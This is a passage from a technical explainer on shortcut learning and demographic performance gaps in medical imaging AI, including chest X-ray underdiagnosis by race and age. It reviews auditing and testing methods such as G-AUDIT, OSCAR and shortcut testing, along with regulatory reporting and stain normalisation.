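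The real differences between groups are large enough for either to happen. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a reply to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, reports that among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White women and 9% of Asian and Black women have no finding. Among women under 40, the share is 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. The authors expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in such data.

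### Ranking and thresholds in 117 models

If a shared threshold causes the differences in error rates between groups, a model should still rank patients equally well within each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* with 117 models, one for each combination of nine sets of image features and 13 chest X-ray findings. They chose each model's threshold to catch 80% of the positive validation images and applied it to every patient.

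Within MIMIC-CXR and within CheXpert, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC or in the share of positive images it detected, but false alarm rates did differ by race. The table shows the gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest rates, in false alarms per 100 images without the finding.

| | Models with a significant difference | Median difference per 100 images |
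|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 107 | 12 |
| CheXpert | 54 | 6 |
| Patients from all hospitals together | 117 | 21 |

The last row shows that a difference between hospitals can easily look like a difference between races. In the pooled data, one model wrongly flagged a collapsed lung in 34% of Asian patients' images and 11% of Hispanic patients' images. But most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, and all the Hispanic patients came from Boston. Pooling also produced significant race differences in AUROC in 40 models, and all of these differences disappeared when each hospital was analyzed separately.

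The results fit the threshold explanation, but the groups are so small that the test could easily miss an AUROC difference of 0.05. A shared threshold also doesn't explain why the scores are shifted, only how the shift leads to unequal error rates. Differences in X-ray view and age can't fully account for the shift, because 88 of the 117 models still had significant race differences in false alarms when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of the same hospital, view and age band. The rest of the shift could come from other illnesses or from the models' use of race.

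Age is different because, even within hospitals, 64 of the models had significant differences in AUROC between age groups. Moving the threshold would not help these models tell ill from healthy patients in the age groups where their ranking is poor.

### Does the network use race?

We cannot tell from a probe whether a model uses race to diagnose, as the example with two features showed. Glocker and colleagues demonstrated this with real networks by training probes to recognise patients' race in CheXpert from the features of four networks. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.78 with a disease network trained on everyone, 0.79 with one trained only on White patients, and 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67. The probe's success is therefore almost no evidence of what a network learned while training to detect disease.

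The team then asked how much of the gap was due to who was in the test set. Black patients in CheXpert are on average 5–8 years younger than Asian and White patients. The team resampled the test sets to have equal numbers from each race, with similar ages and disease prevalence. The table shows the error rates before and after resampling.

| Error | Images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
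| Ill patient labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs missed | CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |

After resampling, the gap between Black and White patients for "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 on MIMIC-CXR. This is good evidence against a race shortcut for that label. Resampling changes which patients are counted but not their scores, so if the network raised a score because the patient was Black, the gap should have remained.

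For fluid around the lungs, the gap remained after resampling, at 6 points on CheXpert and 5 on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks are worse at detecting it in Black patients. Their CheXpert results support this, with an AUROC after resampling of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.89, so the network distinguished patients with fluid from those without it at least as well among Black patients as among White patients, but gave Black patients lower scores.

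To find out whether race explained the lower scores, the team examined the network's 1,024 features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. Patients separated by disease along the first direction. Race and sex formed no visible pattern, while young patients clustered with those who had no finding. The team also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its first direction mainly reflected sex, its second disease, and its third and fourth race. A network can evidently encode race strongly but largely separately from disease.

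But the output layer can use any direction, including ones too subtle to see in a plot, so the scores matter more than the plots. On the resampled CheXpert test set, the distribution of fluid scores differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other two groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network uses race, but could not rule out a weak effect.

They also swapped the networks between hospitals. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR showed nearly the same race gaps on CheXpert as the network trained on CheXpert did, and the same held in reverse. They took this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients and not from bias learned in training. But in both training sets, Black patients had fluid around the lungs less often than White patients (33% versus 41% of images in CheXpert, 16% versus 27% in MIMIC-CXR). A network trained on either set could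 have learned to lower Black patients' scores, which weakens the argument.

### Wrong labels, few cases and disease that is hard to see

Doctors already overlook some diseases more often in certain groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give the example of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in Black patients. They suspect that their networks learned such errors from the records and amplified them. They also warn that nobody had checked whether the software that extracts labels from reports works equally well for all groups. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the software's F1 score against radiologists was only 0.76.

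*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* points out a difficulty with this account. The training and test images came from a random split of the same records, so bias in the training labels would also be in the test labels. If the labels are biased, a network that merely reproduced the bias would show no gap in error rates between groups. If the labels are sound, the network can't have learned bias from them. Amplification could still explain a gap, since a network that exaggerated the label errors would show one even when tested against biased labels. But the error rates alone can't distinguish amplification from an ordinary shift in scores.

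Faulty labelling software cannot fully explain the performance gaps between demographic groups. CheXzero learned without disease labels and still had gaps on images that radiologists had labelled specifically for evaluation. Errors by the radiologists who wrote the original reports may still contribute.

A shortage of training cases is a popular explanation for the differences between groups, but the evidence for it is mixed. It fits the X-ray results poorly. Asian patients account for only 4% of the images that Glocker and colleagues took from MIMIC-CXR, yet the network underdiagnosed them less often than White patients, who account for 77%. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some networks on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and the race differences in false alarms persisted, although the final classifiers still learned from unbalanced data. A shortage is more plausible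 in pathology, where the training collections contain few Black patients. But the Harvard team found that models sometimes did worse in one group even when the groups were of similar size.

Disease may also be harder to see in some patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks underdiagnosed were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion, which can be small, and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. Any model would miss more disease in a group with more lesions and less fluid. In *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for detecting cancer on CT scans, a standard network, U-Net, detected 33% of cancers in patients aged 20–40 and 53% in those aged 60–80. The gap could reflect how the tumours look, how few young patients have them, or both.

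### Gaps traced to a shortcut

In the clearest cases, described earlier, Olesen and colleagues tied the sex difference in detecting collapsed lungs to chest drains, and Lotter tied part of the race gap in underdiagnosis to the X-ray view. Both explanations can hold even if the model doesn't recognise the patient's sex or race.

The best evidence for a demographic shortcut concerns age. Askari and Golnari altered the features of their foundation models so that a linear classifier could no longer reliably recover age, race or sex. They then retrained the disease classifiers and measured the gaps again.

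| Gap in underdiagnosis on CheXpert | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with 60–80 | 17 → 5 points | 14 → 10 points |
| 40–60, compared with 60–80 | 9 → 4 points | 7 → 5 points |
| Black, compared with White | 10 → 4 points | 11 → 10 points |

The diagnoses changed when the age information was removed, so the classifiers had been using something linked to age, though not necessarily age itself. Many signs of disease become more common with age, and the procedure may have removed some of them too, which would fit the fall of 0.01–0.02 in AUROC. Askari and Golnari also erased all three attributes at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown. For race, the change on BiomedCLIP was too uncertain to be more than a hint, and there was hardly any change on RAD-DINO. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* also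 reports that correcting for shortcuts can close gaps on the original hospital's data, but often not elsewhere.

It is easier to show that a model uses a patient's race or sex when it reads them in words, because researchers can change the words and keep everything else the same. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the stated race and sex. With simple instructions, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, and in four of these it was lower for Black patients. There were no significant differences when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that vision-language models given no image still produced diagnoses, and that these followed the patient's demographic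 description.

The pathology gaps remain unexplained. Kun-Hsing Yu, who led the Harvard study, says that the models rely on patterns specific to demographic groups. His team proposes, among other explanations, that the models detect mutations typical of a cancer and so do worse in groups where those mutations are rarer. But a tumour's mutations are part of the disease, so in that case the models would be less accurate for some groups without using a demographic shortcut.

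The cause of the higher miss rate for fluid around the lungs in Black patients is also unknown. Prevalence and age do not explain it, and neither the probes nor the feature plots could show whether race does. An experiment could settle this by changing how strongly a network encodes race and measuring whether the gap in miss rates changes too. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing is based on this idea.

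## How can a shortcut be found before patients are harmed?

Shortcut testing requires training many versions of a model, so it helps to have a particular shortcut in mind first. Tests that take less computation can suggest one, and the one that takes the least needs only the training data.

### Auditing the dataset

A network can learn a shortcut only if some feature both predicts the label and shows in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that measures these two properties for every attribute in a dataset's records. It was developed at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) illustrates the problem with photographs from a cancer clinic and a general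 skin clinic that used different cameras. Staff at the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside a growth to track its size, so a model could learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer.

The first property is utility, or how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

Utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The difference is how much a model could lower its average cross-entropy loss by knowing only the attribute. In the two-hospital example, recognising the hospital lowered the loss from 0.440 to 0.354, so the hospital's utility is about 0.09. G-AUDIT then rescales this difference so that an attribute that matches the label perfectly scores 1.

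The second property is detectability, or how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. Drenkow and colleagues train a network to do this, test it on images it was not trained on, and measure how much its predictions reveal about the true values. If one hospital has more ill patients, the network could predict the hospital from signs of the disease. To prevent this, the researchers train one network on ill patients only and another on healthy patients only.

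They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The main suspected shortcuts are the year and the image's original size. Every image had been resized and cropped to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that original size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. An audit limited to race, sex and age would have missed this possible shortcut.

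Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but has no utility, so training on this dataset does not reward a network for using it. A model could still do worse on dark skin because it was trained on too few examples, which neither the detectability nor the utility figure measures.

To find out how much a shortcut with a utility as small as 0.05 could reduce a network's performance, the team added an artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the diagnosis, and trained a network on each version. They then tested the networks on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. For a mark as useful as the year or the image size, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark is always visible and its link to the diagnosis reverses completely. At a new hospital, the link would more often disappear.

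A high score on both measures justifies investigating an attribute but does not prove that it is a shortcut. The attribute may be medically relevant, so Drenkow and colleagues leave the final judgement to experts in the field. Its utility may also come from its correlation with another attribute. In the earlier example, most of hospital A's patients belonged to group 1, so an audit of the pooled data would flag the group as well as the hospital, even though the group does not predict disease within either hospital.

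A low score is reassuring only for attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues say that their procedure would automatically reveal shortcuts such as chest drains, but it could only do this if the dataset listed which patients had one. In the NIH's images, a radiologist first had to label the drains by hand. Even basic details are often missing. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* (Dulaney and Virostko, 2024) found 83 human cancer studies with demographic data among the archive's 189 studies. *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* (Carey) cites a review of 23 public chest X-ray collections, only 17% of which reported race or ethnicity.

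There is some evidence that the two measures predict what networks will learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced them, checked the method against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified artefacts almost too faint to see.

### Probing the model

A probe can test whether a trained disease model encodes a suspect attribute, but a positive result is only weak evidence that the model uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an experiment. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on two sets of 10,000 CheXpert images. In the biased set, 99.5% of the images were of women with fluid or men without it. In the balanced set, sex and fluid were unrelated.

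With one network design, a probe recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.92 after biased training and 0.91 after balanced training. With a second design, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.76. But the biased networks performed far worse on patients who did not fit the pattern in the biased training data. On a balanced test set divided into four groups by sex and disease, the biased network with the first design was right for only 26% of patients in its worst group.

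A probe that fails to find an attribute is more informative than one that succeeds, though a simple probe may miss an attribute that a more flexible one would find. The robustness index for pathology models also measures a model's features rather than its diagnoses.

### Splitting the results

The most direct check for harm is to calculate the model's error rates separately for each hospital, machine and group of patients. An overall figure can hide a very bad result. Suppose a model has an overall sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) of S, and a group makes up a share x of the ill patients. If every missed patient belongs to that group, its sensitivity is

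S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) apply this to Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product, in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. Its average sensitivity across 27 studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets they reviewed. A product could miss every ill patient in a group that size and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the product performs.

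Small groups also make the split results imprecise. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs roughly

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

ill patients in each group. Walston and colleagues use a slightly different formula and get 139. If 10% of those tested have tuberculosis, that means about 1,400 patients of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small to compare the sexes. Detecting a gap is harder still. With 139 ill patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, larger than several of the race gaps on chest X-rays.

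Breaking down a model's results by hospital or patient group can point to a hospital shortcut, as in the two-hospital example. But if the model misses disease more often in one group than in another, that difference alone does not show why. Testing on data from an external hospital helps only if the shortcut fails there, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

### Matching the test patients

Another way to test whether a model uses a suspect attribute is to build a test set in which that attribute no longer predicts the disease. The developer resamples the images until the disease is equally common in every hospital or group, then compares the model's performance on this set with its performance on the original.

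The earlier model, which had an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital and scored every image from A above every image from B, had a pooled AUROC of 0.85 on the original patients. If A and B instead supply equal numbers of test images with the same disease prevalence, its pooled AUROC falls to 0.60. Half the pairs of ill and healthy patients then come from the same hospital, and the model ranks 70% of those correctly. In a quarter of the pairs, the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them all correctly. In the remaining quarter, the ill patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, and the model ranks them all incorrectly.

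AUROC = ½ × 0.70 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.60

The fall from 0.85 to 0.60 shows that the model uses the shortcut. The score is below 0.70 because the model still ranks patients by hospital, which now only adds errors. A model that did not use the hospital would score about the same on both test sets.

Matching can make a sound model look bad if the patients who remain are harder to diagnose. In the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, matching on falls and pain may have removed many of the obvious fractures along with the confounding. Matching can also make a biased model look sound, because nobody can match patients on a variable the hospital didn't record. It also discards patients, often from groups that were already small. The method is still worth using, since it helped Glocker and colleagues narrow down the possible causes of the race gaps they found.

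### Covering the diseased region

If a model can detect a lung disease after someone has covered the lungs, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tried this on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest. They used existing software outlines to cover the lungs or to cover everything else, and repeated both with rectangles, which conceal the lungs' shape. A network trained on complete images gave these results for fluid around the lungs:

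| Part of the X-ray left visible | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs (exact outline) | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs (exact outline) | 0.47 |
| Only the lungs and what lies close to them (rectangle) | 0.91 |

The first two rows look like strong evidence of a shortcut, but the third suggests that real signs of disease may partly explain them. The fluid collects around the lungs, so an outline of the visible lung may leave some of it outside. Covering the outlined area would then leave the sign of disease in the image, and showing only that area would remove it.

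Covering the whole rectangle avoids most of this problem. Networks that Sourget and colleagues trained and tested on such images reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who viewed a sample of the images with the lungs covered found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. So PadChest contains strong cues that a doctor would not recognise as disease. But with the lungs covered, these networks had to rely on such cues, so their scores don't show how much a network trained on uncovered images relies on them.

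The cues did not carry over to another hospital. On complete images from ChestX-ray14, the networks trained with the lung rectangle covered had AUROCs of 0.52–0.58 for five diseases. Part of this drop may come from training on covered images and testing on complete ones, but networks trained on complete images also did much worse on ChestX-ray14 than on PadChest, with AUROCs of 0.56–0.72.

Covering the diseased region cannot reveal a shortcut inside it. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc covered, the AUROC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, so the networks appeared to be using the right region. The team then slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of one class but not the other, and the AUROC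 rose to 1.0. The networks were evidently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own. Disc size also varies between populations, so this shortcut could harm some groups more than others.

### Heat maps and OSCAR

A heat map can suggest where a shortcut is without anyone guessing first. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which covers different parts of the image and records how the output changes. In one X-ray, it highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. Pacemakers are common in heart patients but do not enlarge the heart, so this shortcut was easy to understand. In images with the lungs covered, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. For glaucoma, it highlighted the optic disc, which would have reassured a doctor even though the network may have been using the disc's size.

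A heat map can show where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. It is also poorly suited to detecting noise or contrast that covers the whole image. A person who looks at a few examples may remember the striking ones.

OSCAR, the method developed by Achara and colleagues, replaces this inspection with a statistic for the whole dataset. To test whether a disease model uses sex, it works as follows:

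1. Train two more networks on data in which sex and disease are unrelated. One predicts the disease and serves as a baseline, and the other predicts sex.
2. Make a heat map for every test image with all three networks. Divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank across the test set.
3. Use regression to remove from the suspect model's ranking, and from the sex network's, whatever the baseline's ranking can explain. Then correlate what is left.

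A high correlation means that the suspect model shifts from the baseline towards the regions that reveal sex. After biased training on CheXpert, the correlation was 0.90–0.92 with one network design and 0.76–0.80 with another. For Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, it was 0.89. When the team added more patients who did not fit the link between sex and fluid, up to 40% of the training set, the correlation on chest X-rays fell towards zero. The probe's AUROC barely changed with the first network design, so OSCAR tracks how much a model uses sex much better than a probe does.

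OSCAR also maps which regions contribute most. On photographs of faces, where the networks had learned to predict blond hair from gender, the lower face stood out. On chest X-rays the signal was spread widely, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. To check the maps, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the highlighted regions when running the models. On faces, this raised one network's accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%, which is good evidence that the map had highlighted the right regions. On X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose from 26% to 30% with one network design and fell from 35% to 33% with the other, so the X-ray maps are much less convincing.

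The method requires a recorded attribute, enough data to train a balanced baseline, and images aligned so that a region shows the same part of the body in every patient. The evidence is also correlational. If signs of a disease lie where the sexes differ, two networks could use the same region for different reasons. The significance test may also overstate significance, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent, although neighbouring regions in a heat map tend to have similar values.

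### Changing one thing in the image

An experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation. If a developer changes only one attribute of an image and the model's diagnosis changes, the model uses that attribute.

Brightness, sharpness and zoom are easy to change in this way. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which uses a large language model to automate the process. The developer describes where the model will be used, and ModelAuditor chooses suitable alterations and measures, then runs hundreds of tests in under ten minutes for less than $0.50. Kuhn and Buettner specified that a prize-winning melanoma classifier would receive smartphone pictures from rural clinics. In the resulting tests, modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. On real images from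 other hospitals, which varied in lighting and framing, its AUROC dropped by more than 15%.

The conclusions in ModelAuditor's written report also need checking. The report states that the classifier would miss every third melanoma under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half. The tests also do not show that the classifier uses a shortcut, because an acquisition shift could also explain the drop. A test shows a shortcut only if changing the image pushes the diagnosis in the direction that the training data would predict. For example, making an image look as if it came from the hospital with more ill patients would push the diagnosis towards "ill".

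Objects and anatomy are harder to change. Sourget and colleagues describe two methods that edit part of a scan using diffusion models, which generate realistic images. One automatically marks the area to alter. The other, RadEdit, takes a text instruction and two marked areas, one to change and one to protect. A developer could use such a tool to remove a chest drain from the image while keeping the collapsed lung, then see whether the score falls.

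The result depends on how accurate the edit is. An image generator learns from the same confounded data as the disease model, so when it removes the drain it may also make the lung look slightly more inflated. For race, nobody knows exactly what to change, and some of the traits that Lang and colleagues' generator altered may have come from the X-ray view rather than from race.

### Shortcut testing

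Brown and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the model instead of the image. The steps of their method, published in 2023 and known as ShorT, are as follows, using age as the example:

1. Give the disease network a second output that predicts age from the same internal features.
2. Train several versions that differ in how the second output's error affects those shared features. In some versions training rewards features that reveal age, and in others it penalises them.
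3. Freeze each version and use a probe to measure how strongly it encodes age.
4. Measure each version's fairness gap between age groups, and check that it still detects the disease well.
5. Test whether the gap rises and falls with the encoding.

Here are made-up results for four versions of two disease models. The probe predicts whether a patient is over 60, and the gap is the difference between the two age groups' rates of missed disease, in percentage points.

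| How training treats age | Probe AUROC | Gap in model 1 | Gap in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 0.60 | 3 | 9 |
| Weak penalty | 0.70 | 5 | 8 |
| Ignored | 0.80 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward | 0.90 | 13 | 9 |

The two models can't be told apart in the ordinary version, where age is ignored, because both encode age equally well and have a gap of 9 points. In model 1, the gap grows as age is encoded more strongly, so a shortcut probably causes most of it. In model 2, the gap stays the same, so weakening the encoding would not reduce it, and the developer should check the labels, the threshold or how visible the disease is in each age group.

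Both patterns seem to occur in practice. In Achara and colleagues' summary of ShorT's results on clinical tasks, models often encode age or sex, but this does not always cause unfair predictions. They also cite work on artificial brain scans in which networks encoded some signals without using them for the main task.

ShorT is the most direct of these tests for a demographic shortcut, but a positive result can have another cause. Training that suppresses age may also suppress signs of disease, which can shrink the gap by making the model worse for everyone. The accuracy check in step 4 guards against this. A flat result is only weak evidence against a shortcut if the encoding hardly varied between versions. Askari and Golnari's erasure experiment in effect compared only two levels of encoding, and more levels would show whether the gap follows a consistent trend.

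### What developers report

Walston and colleagues found that few published evaluations of commercial radiology products report performance by patient group. Their study, described in Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), reviewed 545 evaluations of 252 products. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age group or race, but only 83 gave the product's performance for any such group. Of those 83, 77 also gave the number of patients in the group, and they covered 52 products. Only eight evaluations gave both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

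Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group, and manufacturer funding made no clear difference. More than half of the products (135) had only one published evaluation, so a performance gap between groups that this evaluation did not report would go unnoticed.

Regulators' records are no more detailed. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* found that only 3.6% of 692 approvals between 1995 and 2023 reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give the patients' ages. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the products it examined that were approved in Japan had published results by age, sex or ethnicity. None of the package inserts gave results by hospital, the figures most likely to expose a hospital shortcut. Three products (15%) reported results by scanner manufacturer.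 One of these, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on one make of scanner and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient.

Evidence of what happens to patients is even rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the US market to a registered prospective trial. Three had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Pathology has few devices to study, with only nine of 1,430 authorised devices according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

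### Who has to look

FDA guidance is not binding on manufacturers. In a draft of January 2025, the agency recommended independent test data, results by subgroup and a plan for monitoring performance after launch. Kuhn and Buettner overstate both FDA guidance and the European Union's AI Act when they write that these now mandate systematic audits of high-risk medical AI.

The AI Act is binding. As adopted in 2024, it classifies most diagnostic software as high-risk. Makers of this software must check their data for bias, use data suited to the places where the system will run, and monitor the system once it is on the market. The instructions for use must report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The Act does not explicitly require a test at an outside hospital, and under its original timetable these duties do not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

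Regulatory authorisation doesn't rule out a shortcut. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA approval or the European CE mark indicates that a product works for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the evidence they submit. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) says that US federal requirements are narrowing and argues that health system leaders have the most direct leverage, because they decide which tools to buy and keep. He offers them a checklist to use before purchase and contract clauses that require vendors to disclose more.

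Dataset audits, OSCAR and ShorT require the training data or the ability to train new models, so in practice the developer has to run them. A hospital that can only feed images into a finished product can still split the results by machine and patient group, match its test patients, cover parts of the images and alter their brightness. For this it needs enough ill patients and reliable diagnoses to compare the results with. Few hospitals could quickly collect the 1,400 patients of each sex in the tuberculosis example, so several would have to share their results.

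## Can hospital and scanner signals be removed?

Developers have tried to remove hospital signals by changing the training images, the training process or the features of finished models. Most of these methods are meant to reduce both hospital shortcuts and poor performance on unfamiliar images, but the two problems need different tests. Camelyon17-WILDS measures only a network's performance on unfamiliar images.

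### Cleaning the X-rays

The simplest remedy is to remove known cues from the data. A developer can crop off markers and text, correct images that an archive stored with black and white reversed, and drop views that only some hospitals use. But hospital signals appear in so many parts of an X-ray that a network can usually find another cue. In the studies described earlier, Dack and Dai's network still recognised which collection an X-ray came from after it was cropped to the lungs, and neither cropping nor using only PA views made disease networks reliable at new hospitals.

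These steps still make sense as quality control, since a reversed image is an error whether or not it affects the network's predictions. But cropping to a tight outline of the lungs can remove the fluid around them, as may have happened in the study by Sourget and colleagues.

### Making the stains match

Pathologists' slides differ most visibly in colour, so developers often recolour them to match a reference slide. This is stain normalisation. The older Reinhard method treats each colour channel separately:

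New value = (old value − slide mean) / slide spread × reference spread + reference mean

After colour normalisation, every slide has the same average colour and the same variation around it. But tumours often have densely packed nuclei, which take up the purple dye and make the slide more purple. Normalisation may therefore remove some signs of disease along with differences in staining.

The Macenko method works with the dyes instead. If a layer of dyed tissue lets through 25% of the light, two such layers let through 25% of 25%, or about 6%. The logarithm of brightness therefore falls in proportion to the amount of dye, and on this scale the effects of the two dyes add up. The method converts the slide to logarithms, estimates the colour of each dye from the pixels, calculates how much of each dye is in every pixel, and recolours the slide using the reference slide's dye colours. A slide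 with many nuclei should therefore keep its extra purple dye.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) compares Reinhard and Macenko normalisation on lymph-node slides, using training sets in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Reinhard protected foundation models from the shortcut less well than Macenko did. When hospital and diagnosis matched completely in training, several models had an AUROC near zero even after Reinhard normalisation. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would score 0.5 on a balanced test set, so the test set evidently reversed the training link between hospital and diagnosis, and the models followed the hospital almost every time.

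Normalisation can also introduce new errors. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* states that the result depends on the choice of reference, and that normalisation may over-correct very dark or pale slides and damage the detail that shows cell shape. These methods also do not correct a scanner's sharpness or compression, so a network can still recognise a hospital by its scanner.

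With stain augmentation, the developer varies the slides' colours at random during training, instead of making them all the same, so that colour no longer predicts anything. The new hospital's slides then need no recolouring. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised stain augmentation closed the gap between internal and external accuracy on a dataset closely related to Camelyon17-WILDS. No general-purpose method has done as well on Camelyon17-WILDS itself. The result makes sense if staining causes most of the difference between these hospitals, and stain augmentation would help less where the scanner matters more.

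Augmentation works best when the developer trains the whole network. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* notes that few institutions have the data or computing power to train a foundation model, so most developers start with a pretrained model whose features are already fixed. Even the most accurate of these models needs a robustness test, because among 306 models tested under simulated stain changes, a higher AUROC did not mean greater robustness.

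### Adding another hospital

Training on images from more hospitals can create a shortcut, even though it is the obvious way to prepare a model for unfamiliar images. In the earlier two-hospital example, recognising hospital A does not lower the loss when the network is trained only on A's images. Once the developer adds images from hospital B, where the disease is much rarer, telling the two hospitals apart lowers the loss by 19%.

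In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a second hospital's images to the training set does harm, using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They scored each network by its accuracy for the worst-served group of patients across both hospitals. In 43% of the settings, the network trained on two hospitals did worse than the network trained on one, even though the test patients came from both hospitals and the extra images made the training set more like the test set. They attribute the harm to the link between hospital and disease that the extra data introduced.

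They also tried balancing the data, which removes the link by making the disease equally common at both hospitals. This sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. One likely reason is that balancing discards many images. To raise B's prevalence from 2% to 30%, a developer would have to keep all 20 of its ill patients but only 47 of its 980 healthy ones. Lowering A's prevalence to 2% would mean discarding 286 of its 300 ill patients. Giving the rare patients more weight avoids discarding images, but the model still has only 20 patients from which to learn how the disease looks at hospital B.

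Adding a hospital to the training data doesn't always do harm. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospital systems had the highest AUROC of their three main networks when tested in Indiana, even though it had clearly learned to tell the two systems apart. Whether another hospital helps seems to depend on how much variety it adds and how far its disease prevalence differs from that of the others. Developers can check the difference in prevalence before training.

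### Changing what training rewards

If the data can't be balanced, training can penalise a network for treating hospitals differently. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods, all of which require each training image to be labelled with its hospital.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty when the features are distributed differently at different hospitals:

Loss = average error + λ × (squared difference in feature means + squared difference in feature covariances)

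The covariances describe how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital's dye shifts a feature upwards, the network has to stop using that feature or learn a version of it that the dye doesn't affect.

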